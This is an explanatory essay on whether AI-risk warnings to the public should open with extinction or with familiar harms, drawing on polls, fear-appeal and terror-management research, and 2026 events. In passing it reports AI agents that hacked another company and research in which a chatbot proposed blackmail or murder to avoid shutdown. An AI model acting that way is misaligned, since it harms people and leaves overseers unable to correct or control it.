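# Whether to open with extinction risk or with everyday harms when warning the public about AI

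## The dispute over how to open

People who warn the public about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what to say first. Many of them believe that advanced AI could kill everyone on Earth, and some of these people think a warning should open with that claim. Others who share this belief would begin with harms the audience already recognises, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children, and raise extinction after earning some trust. The evidence comes from risk communication research, which studies how people respond to warnings about dangers such as smoking or climate change, and from a few tests of AI messages, most from 2025 and 2026.

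Suppose a campaigner in the United States knocks on a door and has two minutes of a voter's attention. He could begin this way:

> "The big AI companies are trying to build machines smarter than any human being. They don't know how to control a machine like that, and plenty of scientists in the field think it could kill every one of us. I want Congress to stop them."

Or he could begin this way:

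> "Do you know anyone who's just left college and can't find work? Companies have started giving entry-level jobs to AI. Chatbots are also talking to twelve-year-olds at midnight, and hardly any law covers what the chatbots say."

In the jobs version, he saves extinction risk for the end. If the voter is still nodding with thirty seconds left, he adds that the same companies are working on something far more powerful, that they can't control it, and that it could kill everybody.

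With the extinction script, the voter hears the claim the campaigner cares about most right away, but she may stop taking him seriously by his second sentence. The jobs script is easier to agree with, but if her phone rings after a minute, she will have heard only a complaint about work and chatbots.

### Three strategies, two of which look alike

*Extinction-first* means opening with the claim that AI could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity, leaving people alive but with no say over their future. *Everyday-harms-first* means opening with present, familiar harms of AI and raising extinction with the same audience later, perhaps a minute later on a doorstep or a year later in a newsletter. *Everyday-harms-only* means campaigning on familiar harms without planning to raise extinction with that audience.

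People often mistake everyday-harms-only for everyday-harms-first because the two scripts can be identical for the first ninety seconds. They differ in what the campaigner plans to tell the voter next. This distinction affects what can be concluded from the November 2026 midterm elections. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed having an AI data centre in their community, and that winning candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas had made the issue a central part of their campaigns. This is decent evidence that a local grievance about AI can help a candidate, but not that voters drawn in by concern about electricity bills will keep listening when the campaigner turns to extinction.

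Some campaigners warn only about everyday harms out of conviction, not as a tactic. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions, describes an "AI ethics" camp that wants society to deal with the harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and mass surveillance. Some in that camp regard talk of extinction as a distraction from these harms. A campaigner who does fear extinction but permanently adopts their message is in an odder position, since he has stopped warning people about what he fears.

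### The claim itself, and how it reached the public

Texas Public Radio defines superintelligence as AI systems more intelligent than humans in all domains. Loss of control would occur if such a system pursued goals its makers had not chosen and nobody could correct it or switch it off. Extinction risk is the chance that everyone dies as a result.

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned of human extinction from AI for many years. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he said that the field aims to build AI far smarter than all humans "and we don't know how to do that safely". He also cited a survey of AI researchers in which, by his account, the median respondent put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 10%. Many specialists reject the claim. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the fear of an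 unstoppable takeover overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling AI. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that the warnings are sincere but argues that they are wrong and bad for AI safety.

The warning that AI could cause human extinction first reached a mass audience in 2023. That March an open letter called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) notes that the pause letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but that the public then took up AI for work,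 school and children's birthday parties and stopped talking about the end of the world. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title leads with extinction, and Soares has urged others who share his fear to be as candid. The subject regained wide attention in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that swarms of its own agents had hacked another company and after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned on 8 September. The chief executives of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and President Trump called the warnings a hoax. That month Steve Bannon, who talks about job losses and child safety, joined forces at a Washington conference with Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

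### Framing and ordering

Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, while ordering means choosing the sequence in which to present the same claims, within one message or over months. The two doorstep scripts differ in both respects, and separating the effects would take four scripts. With only two, if the jobs script did better, nobody could tell whether talking about jobs helped because it came first or because it was included at all.

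| | Jobs in the opening slot | Extinction in the opening slot |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | "AI is taking beginner jobs. It could also kill everyone." | "AI could kill everyone. It is also taking beginner jobs." |
| One claim | "AI is taking beginner jobs." | "AI could kill everyone." |

The two-claim scripts make the same claims in different orders, so comparing them tests ordering. Comparing the one-claim scripts tests framing, because each script puts a different claim in the same slot.

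Most of the studies cited in this dispute, including a 2025 test that ranked AI-risk themes against one another, compared frames, but people quote the results as if they showed which frame should come first. If "AI is taking beginner jobs" does better than "AI could kill everyone", that favours warning only about everyday harms. It doesn't show whether hearing about jobs first makes a voter more receptive to the extinction claim. It might make her less receptive, because she has come to think of AI as a labour problem.

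Listeners can also leave before the message ends. A voter who hears "AI is taking beginner jobs. It could also kill everyone." but closes the door after the first sentence has in effect received the jobs-only script. Researchers who pay participants to read to the end will not observe this. A ten-minute survey also can't test the version of the everyday-harms-first approach that unfolds over a year.

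### Ways to judge a message

Even a clean comparison needs a measure of success, and campaigners use several without always saying which one they mean. The simplest is whether the voter keeps listening. Another is belief, or whether she now thinks AI could cause extinction. *Concern* is how worried people say they are about AI when a pollster asks, and *salience* is how high they rank AI among the issues that matter to them. Action includes phoning her representative, giving money or changing her vote. The last measure is support for a policy, which can vary with the policy in question, since a voter may back a rule on children's chatbots but be indifferent to a treaty to halt superintelligence.

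These measures can differ widely. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A politician would still want to know how many of the 86% will vote on the issue. AI as Normal Technology argues that concern about AI is high but its salience is very low, and the 2026 polls support this.

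### What Americans already think

In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% of 1,397 adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and that 70% expected it to reduce the number of jobs. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on an October poll by the AP-NORC Center, in which 64% said AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. This similarity fits poorly with the view that the public cares about jobs but finds loss of control too strange to think about.

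How many Americans expect extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a survey by the magazine The Argument of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covered an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, conducted from 9 to 13 October, in which 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The shares are much larger when the wording is softer. About two-thirds saw a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity in a September poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey were at least somewhat concerned that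 future AI could threaten human survival.

A person can be somewhat concerned about an event she thinks quite unlikely, so 27% and 73% may both be accurate. The figures near 30% are the safer guide to how many voters would already agree with an extinction-first opening. The difference between 27% in June and 33% in October shouldn't count as a trend, because the pollsters worded their questions differently and one surveyed only registered voters.

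The ABC poll also covered other risks, and extinction ranked last. Among respondents, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computers, 65% of AI eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions, and 54% of greater economic inequality. Republicans were less likely than Democrats to see a high risk of extinction, at 24% against 40%. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents, which are central to the extinction argument.

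All this seems to favour opening with everyday harms, but campaigners who choose job loss because they think it is what people fear may be choosing badly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's March survey, only 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, so most workers see this as a problem for other people. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported on Chapman University's yearly survey of fears, conducted in the spring. AI harming the political process ranked third among all fears and AI hurting the economy seventh. AI replacing humans at work ranked well below both, somewhere in the top 25.

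Salience is much lower, and it falls further the more a question forces people to choose between issues. When Pew Research Center asked registered voters to rate 16 issues one at a time, 44% called AI very important to their vote, which put it eleventh, compared with 84% for the economy (*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, October 2026). The Argument counted only each voter's top two issues, and 6% of voters named AI. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, people name the country's biggest problem in their own words. "Advancement of computers/technology", the nearest category to AI, drew 1% in August and September 2026 and less than half a percent from May to July. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, and 13% the cost of living. Gallup's September survey began on the 1st, a week before Coxon resigned, so it may have missed some of the argument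 that followed.

In November's exit polls, however, CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the issue that mattered most to them. AI can evidently matter to voters when it takes the form of a nearby data centre.

In The Argument's survey, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but most of them, a quarter of all voters, did not rank AI as a top issue. Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everybody else, and rounding alone could explain the gap. Expecting extinction therefore went with hardly any extra urgency about AI. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see AI affect their own lives.

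People who favor opening with everyday harms would agree with him. They want to start with something voters have seen for themselves, so that voters have some reason to trust the speaker when he makes the larger claim. They fear that a speaker who opens with human extinction will lose most of the audience before he can explain it.

Advocates of opening with extinction risk reply that many people already believe in the risk, but that voters will keep treating it as idle talk while those who believe in it most firmly keep talking about other harms. They argue that delaying the warning wastes time, which may be short given the pace of AI development, and attracts supporters who want only a chatbot law. They add that delay makes speakers look evasive once the audience learns what they believed all along.

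## Why people stop listening, and when alarm holds them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala and colleagues make the fullest case that opening with extinction drives people away. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, where marketing veterans campaign on AI safety. They and their co-authors take the danger of extinction seriously but think most people can't engage with it, and they give three psychological reasons.

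The first reason is that people dislike reminders that they will die, and they protect themselves by playing down or rejecting whatever reminded them. The second is that people underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up, so a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate feels unrealistic. The third is that people have no personal experience to relate the threat to, since nobody has lived through an AI takeover, whereas any parent can imagine losing a child.

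Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the open letter and the one-sentence statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The search data doesn't show whether people who heard an extinction warning stopped listening to it. Neither does their survey, in which extinction ranked last of six themes, because respondents were choosing between one-line messages, not deciding whether to keep reading.

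### Do people flee from thoughts of death?

The first reason depends on terror management theory, which psychologists proposed in the 1980s and which *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* summarises. According to the theory, the knowledge that they will die would cripple people if they didn't have two buffers against it. One is a worldview they share with others, which offers a sense of permanence, and the other is self-esteem, which comes from living up to that worldview. The theory also distinguishes two kinds of defence. Someone who is consciously thinking about death pushes the thought away, for instance by turning off a news report about a death toll or telling herself that she isn't at risk. Once the thought has left her mind, she defends her worldview more fiercely.

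Campaigners worry about the first defence, but the experiments that made the theory famous mostly test the second. In the usual design, some participants write about their own death and others write about something else, such as dental pain. After a distracting task, they all rate an essay that praises their country and one that criticises it. In the early published studies, people who had written about death favoured the patriotic essay more strongly than the others did. In a pooled analysis of such experiments, the average effect of death reminders was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology.

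In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022) repeated one of these experiments, first published in 1994, on a much bigger scale. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report that 21 American laboratories collected data from more than 2,200 people. Half of the labs designed their own version from the published method, and the other half followed a procedure that several of the original researchers had helped to refine. Neither half found the effect. The average difference across labs was 0.07 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero.

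Supporters of the theory don't accept this as a refutation. *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience* cites their argument that flaws in the method made a real effect easy to miss. The labs also ran the experiment between September 2016 and May 2017, on either side of Donald Trump's first election, and at least one of the original researchers had said they wouldn't run it then. But *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported another set of unsuccessful replications. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled 64 results on a related prediction, that reminders of death make people follow whatever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34, but it fell to between −0.36 and 0.15 after corrections for publication bias.

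Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether people push the thought of death away at once. In *Registered Replication Report*, they gathered data from about 3,400 students at 22 labs in 11 countries. The students wrote about death or about dental pain, and many of them then filled in word fragments such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six. They also produced more of these words straight after writing than after a delay, the opposite of what would be expected if people suppressed the thought immediately.

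That is evidence against people leaving immediately, but the effect is tiny and comes from students who had signed up for the task. Rife and colleagues also dropped anyone who left questions blank, which would have excluded the people campaigners want to know about, those who found the topic so unpleasant that they closed the window.

Trippenbach and colleagues call the principles behind their argument well established, but one of them, terror management theory, is less established than that. They also recommend talking about children, and the stories they have in mind are about teenagers who killed themselves. Those stories are reminders of death too, yet Trippenbach and colleagues say they gripped the public. So the subject of death alone can't explain why extinction is hard to listen to.

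### Doubling curves and lived experience

The evidence for the second barrier is better. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people underestimate exponential growth, and even educated people who know about the error still make it. The error affects people's sense of how soon something will happen, but nobody has shown that it makes them stop listening. A speaker can also say that AI might kill everyone without explaining exponential growth. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so the public seems to have grasped its speed without the mathematics. The bias should also affect warnings about jobs, because people who misjudge how fast AI is improving will misjudge how soon it can do their work.

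For the third barrier, Trippenbach and colleagues rely on the self-reference effect, which they define as a tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself. It is plausible that people also pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives, but the authors have stretched a finding about memory to cover attention.

They raise a counterexample themselves. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. The authors count it among the films that mobilised the public, although nuclear war is an existential threat and had never happened on that scale. They answer that nuclear destruction was not remote from experience in 1983, because schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and many millions of people remembered the firebombed cities of the Second World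 War.

This answer fits Germany or Japan better than it fits the people who watched the film. Most Americans alive in 1983 were too young to remember the war, and no city on the US mainland had burned in it. The typical viewer knew burnt cities only from pictures. If pictures are enough, a good film or an alarming incident could supply them for AI. The answer also doesn't help the case for the first barrier, because viewers who could easily picture a burnt city should have found the film a sharper reminder of death, and so had more reason to switch it off.

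### Fear works better with something to do

Health researchers have studied for some seventy years whether frightening people changes what they do. A *fear appeal* is a message that describes a threat in order to change belief or behaviour, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises three ways people resist such messages, which the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. People may avoid thinking about the topic, become hostile to the speaker, or ward the message off by forgetting it, losing interest or denying that the threat matters.

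Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992, is meant to predict when people will resist a warning and when they will act on it. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* explains that the listener makes two judgements. She first considers how severe the threat is and how likely it is to reach her. If it seems serious enough, she then considers *efficacy*, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out. The model gives four possible outcomes for a warning about AI.

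| | She believes she can do something that works | She believes nothing she does will work |
|---|---|---|
| **The threat seems serious** | She tries to reduce the danger, for example by phoning her representative. | She tries to reduce her fear, for example by deciding that the experts exaggerate. |
| **The threat seems slight** | She knows what to do but sees no reason to do it. | She pays little attention. |

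A campaigner who makes the threat more vivid therefore risks pushing listeners towards denial if they have no response they believe in. Listeners who do have one are pushed towards acting on it.

The largest review of the evidence suggests that fear appeals usually work. Tannenbaum, Wilson, Albarracín and colleagues (2015) pooled 127 papers, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This modest effect puts the average person who received the frightening message ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message told people how to respond, and when it asked for a single action instead of a repeated one. In the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), Dolores Albarracín said the team had found no identifiable circumstances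 in which fear appeals backfire.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour. Six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (by 0.71). They advised against using threats unless a pilot study shows that the message also raises efficacy. In 2018 Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues argued that the evidence doesn't support fear appeals. White and Albarracín (2018) replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments.

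Both camps accept that a threat has more effect when people have a response they can carry out. They disagree about whether a threat has a weak effect or does harm when people have no such response. There are only six studies, but they test the combination that matters here, while the big review counts changes in attitude and intention as well as behaviour.

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, admits in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously can feel as powerless as someone with a terminal diagnosis. It suggests writing a letter, going to a protest, giving money or joining a local group. Most people can do all four, but it is harder to believe that any of them would work. A smoker who quits cuts his own risk of lung cancer whatever other smokers do, but a voter who phones Congress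 hardly changes her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe unless a great many others phone too. Even then, the companies have competitors abroad. Fear-appeal research deals mostly with private acts such as quitting smoking, so its results may not carry over well to a threat that only governments can remove.

Warning people about everyday harms doesn't automatically solve this. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. They believed in that response, but it doesn't help a campaigner who wants a law.

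### What gloomy climate messages did

Climate campaigners have argued for years over whether predictions of disaster put people off. The most often cited experiment is in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), by the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They gave 97 undergraduates a news article on global warming. Every article began with the same facts, but half of the students then read about terrible consequences and the rest about possible solutions. Students who read the dire ending became more sceptical that global warming was real, especially if they believed strongly that the world is just. Those who read the hopeful ending became less sceptical.

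In a second experiment, Feinberg and Willer had 45 people unscramble sentences that suggested either that the world is just or that it is unjust. All then watched videos of children in danger from global warming. Those who had unscrambled the just-world sentences were afterwards more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

Feinberg and Willer argue that the death of innocent people contradicts the belief in a just world, and that some people reject the warning to keep that belief. Extinction by AI would be about as unjust as anything could be, so their explanation fits warnings about it well. But the experiments were small, and the first changed both the tone of the article and the remedies it offered. The dire article had none, while the hopeful one had several. Witte's model would predict the same result without assuming a belief in a just world.

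Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team ran a far bigger test, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries, and reported it in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024). They compared 11 kinds of message or exercise with a control condition, measuring belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information about climate change, and effort. To measure effort, they offered participants a tedious number-checking task and paid to plant a real tree for each page completed. The gloomy message raised willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest effect in the study. Other exercises raised belief and policy support the most, by 2.3% and 2.6%. None of the 11 increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

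Vaccine research shows a similar pattern. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles. Fear generally made people search for more information and talk more about vaccination, but it had less influence on their intention to vaccinate. The one study that counted actual vaccinations found no difference between flipcharts with and without a fear appeal.

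Neither body of work fits the idea that alarm makes people stop listening. Frightened people passed the message on more readily than anyone else, but they were no more willing to take tedious action on it. This is encouraging for campaigners who open with extinction risk to get people talking, but much less so for those who do it to get people to attend a meeting.

### The listener who thinks it is silly

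Some people stop listening without ever being frightened. Anyone who looks up AI and extinction soon comes across the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips converts the whole world, people included, into paperclips. One newcomer who read about this and the idea of a sudden explosion in machine intelligence recalled deciding that it was stupid and not worth another minute. Although the newcomer had gone looking for information, the story was so unfamiliar that they dismissed it without weighing the arguments.

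Disbelief and fear can look the same to the speaker because both make people stop listening, but they call for different responses. A frightened listener suspects that the claim is true and needs something to do about it, such as calling Congress. A disbelieving listener needs a reason to take the speaker seriously, and a more alarming message will probably confirm her impression that he is talking nonsense.

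PauseAI considers disbelief the normal first reaction. In its experience, most people respond with ridicule and denial, and feel fear only after long thought. It gives several reasons for the disbelief. Many people have predicted the end of the world, and all of them have been wrong. Most people's knowledge of rogue machines comes from films in which the hero wins. People also find it easier to believe that AI companies are inventing the danger to attract money, or that those who warn about it belong to a cult. Trippenbach and colleagues blame films too, and mention scenarios in which swarms of tiny machines take people apart molecule by molecule.

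A speaker can state the extinction claim without any of this. People already know that computers are fast, store enormous amounts of information and beat the best human players at chess, and the speaker can argue from there. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the research group Palisade Research, has found that people stop listening to specialist vocabulary but not to the claim itself. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, he described striking up conversations in bars, airports and Ubers. He introduces himself as an AI researcher and soon says, "I think we might all die." By his account, people swear and ask to hear more.

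The strangers he spoke to in Ubers couldn't easily leave, and he presumably remembers the ones who were interested. Still, his story does show that people will give time to an idea they don't believe if they find it interesting enough. The YouTube presenter Hank Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it silly to suppose AI would kill us, but he has interviewed someone who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and made a paid video with ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against superintelligence.

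### How many viewers stay

Retention data from video platforms could settle much of this. YouTube shows each creator the share of viewers still watching at every moment of a video, called a retention curve. A creator who made two versions of a video, one opening with jobs and the other with extinction, could see where each version lost viewers. AI safety groups and creators publish view counts, but none appears to have published retention curves.

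The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that ControlAI's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 drew just over 8,000 views in total, while a single paid collaboration with another creator drew 1.6 million. An episode of Green's programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. The difference mostly shows the value of reaching another creator's existing audience. One of ControlAI's collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which, in Witte's terms, combines a severe threat with an easy response. There is no public figure for how many people kept watching after the opening seconds.

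The closest thing to an experiment comes from Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species. He made a video about research in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, and it flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Since he changed only that word, it may well explain some of the increase, although YouTube's recommendations can revive an old video for other reasons. But a title affects whether people click rather than how long they watch, and a chatbot that might murder someone is a smaller and more familiar idea than human extinction.

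Without retention figures, nobody can say which opening convinces more people, because viewers who leave early miss different parts of the argument. Suppose 1,000 people start a video that opens with jobs and gets to extinction after ninety seconds. If 400 are still watching and the speaker convinces a quarter of them, that is 100 people. A speaker who opens with extinction puts the claim to all 1,000 and has to convince only one in ten to match that. If 800 stay for the jobs video, its speaker convinces 200 at the same rate, and the extinction-first speaker needs one in five. His disadvantage is that viewers who leave after ten seconds have heard his claim but none of his reasons.

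### A resignation that outdrew the hacks

In September 2026 an extinction warning held far more public attention than the theory of the three barriers would suggest. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced in a post on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the post had 115 million views by the next day, and it had more than 150 million a day later.

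The agent hacks of that summer had drawn much less coverage, although they had happened and extinction is a forecast. This is evidence against the view that a concrete event always gets more attention than an abstract danger. It is weaker evidence about warnings on jobs and children. Hacks are in the news every day, and these did no known harm to ordinary people, who could relate them to their own lives no more easily than they can extinction.

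Alarming words can't be the whole explanation either. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared Coxon's post with earlier resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a complaint that safety had taken second place to products, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", but it drew only about a million views in two days.

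Lichtenberg considers two explanations for the difference. One is that the public was ready to listen. Opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and by September at least 71% of Americans opposed having one nearby. The other is a cascade, in which people take a claim seriously because they keep seeing it. Early luck with an algorithm can then decide which of several similar posts spreads. Both may apply, since a receptive audience makes a cascade easier to start. He adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one, so the size of the audience isn't evidence that Coxon is right.

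Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gives more weight to the hacks, which had shown people an AI system breaking loose. She also points to how quickly Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, which made it harder to accuse him of speaking out for financial gain.

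Supporters of both strategies can cite this episode. Extinction-first campaigners can say that the bluntest warning reached more people than years of careful ones. Their opponents can reply that its audience was already angry about electricity bills and alarmed by the hacks, so everyday harms had in effect come first. The reply has some force, because Sharma's warning came before most of that and spread much less widely. But three resignations can't separate these causes, because each had a different author and came in a different news week.

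A view on X also means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and the same person can be counted more than once. Coxon certainly won attention, but it's harder to tell whether he kept it, because the polls on extinction from before and after his post aren't comparable. Politicians responded within two days, and Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Much of the public argument then moved from the danger to the people describing it. Big Technology, a newsletter, complained that only two opinions were getting through: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are marketing for AI companies.

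Forlini's main criticism was that Coxon gave the public nothing to do. Coxon named no project to stop and no law to pass, and his one appeal was to fellow researchers, whom he urged to call for different conditions. Other people made up for this by telling their followers to phone their legislators. Forlini noticed the omission after a friend who covers arts and culture, not technology, for a local newsroom sent a message in a group chat. She had taken the warning seriously and wanted to know what to do about the coming AI apocalypse, but Forlini could find no answer for her in Coxon's post.

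## What tests of AI risk messages have measured

The survey in which extinction came last of six themes took place on 20 and 21 October 2025, about two months after the press reported Adam Raine's suicide. Trippenbach and colleagues recruited 1,063 Americans through five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. All the messages were of similar length, so that no theme had an advantage from shorter messages.

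Two of the paper's authors are from the Seismic Foundation, one works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and one works for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They want the public to press for stricter rules on AI, so they had no obvious motive to make warnings about extinction look weak. But the result does support the kind of campaign they recommend.

### What a forced choice can show

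Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), stops people from rating everything highly, as they tend to do when they see messages one at a time.

A simple way to score a message is to count how often people picked it as most compelling, subtract how often they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Scores range from −1 to +1. Every question produces one pick of each kind, so the scores average zero, and some messages will score below zero even if all of them are excellent.

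Suppose 100 people each choose once among the same four messages. The first three columns of figures below show their picks and the resulting scores. The last two show how many of the 100 would sign a petition after reading that message alone, which MaxDiff doesn't measure. All the numbers are invented.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score | Would sign, case A | Would sign, case B |
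|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 | 60 | 6 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +0.25 | 58 | 5 |
| Weapons | 12 | 30 | −0.18 | 52 | 3 |
| Extinction | 8 | 50 | −0.42 | 50 | 1 |

The extinction message persuades half of its readers in case A and one in a hundred in case B, but the scores are the same, so a campaigner can't tell from them which case he is in. He also can't tell how strongly people feel. The eight who found extinction most compelling might be the only ones who would volunteer, and a small group that needs volunteers may care more about those eight than about the average.

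### Jobs first, extinction last

In the real survey, messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. The three messages about children scored more evenly than those on any other theme, so it matters less which one a campaigner uses. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and extinction came last.

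Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". A ranking doesn't support that conclusion, since the survey results fit case A as well as case B. They also say in their summary that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

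Each theme's score also depends on just three sentences. The mental health theme included the line "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Respondents disliked it so much that it lowered the whole theme's score, while the other two messages averaged zero. The extinction theme could also contain one especially unpopular line, or one that did fairly well beside two that failed. However, each theme included several styles of message, such as a plain statement of risk, an appeal to what other people think and a small story, and theme mattered more than style in the study's results.

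The result for weapons doesn't fit their explanation well. They suggest that extinction scored low because it is abstract and remote from people's lives, but very few Americans have experienced an attack with weapons of mass destruction either. They suggest that global tensions raised the weapons score, and note that the survey ran days before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile attack. If so, familiarity from news and films may matter more than personal experience, as seems to have been the case with *The Day After*.

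Responses to other themes also varied with age. People over 65 responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs, although few of them have young children or many working years left. People aged 25 to 34 responded most to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health than other groups did. So respondents weren't simply reacting to whatever threatened them personally, although the argument about personal experience would predict that they were.

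A ranking doesn't explain why people rejected the extinction messages. Some may have found them frightening, others silly, and others true but useless as a reason to contact a politician. Interviews can help identify the reasons. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research in which interviewers showed people metaphors for AI and then asked questions to learn whether the metaphors led them to think in new ways. That project dealt with AI's effects on society, but the same method would suit messages about extinction.

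The survey also did not test whether messages should come in a particular order, though its data might contain some evidence about this. Each question showed four random messages, so some respondents saw jobs before extinction and others saw extinction first. Someone with the raw data could check whether extinction did better among people who had already read about jobs. The evidence would be weak, because after only three questions about nine in ten respondents would have seen at least one message on any given theme.

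Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for the psychology behind their advice. They call for controlled studies that give people different accounts of AI risk and then measure what they think and do.

### A British trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a study in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults material to read about harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports the scores on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

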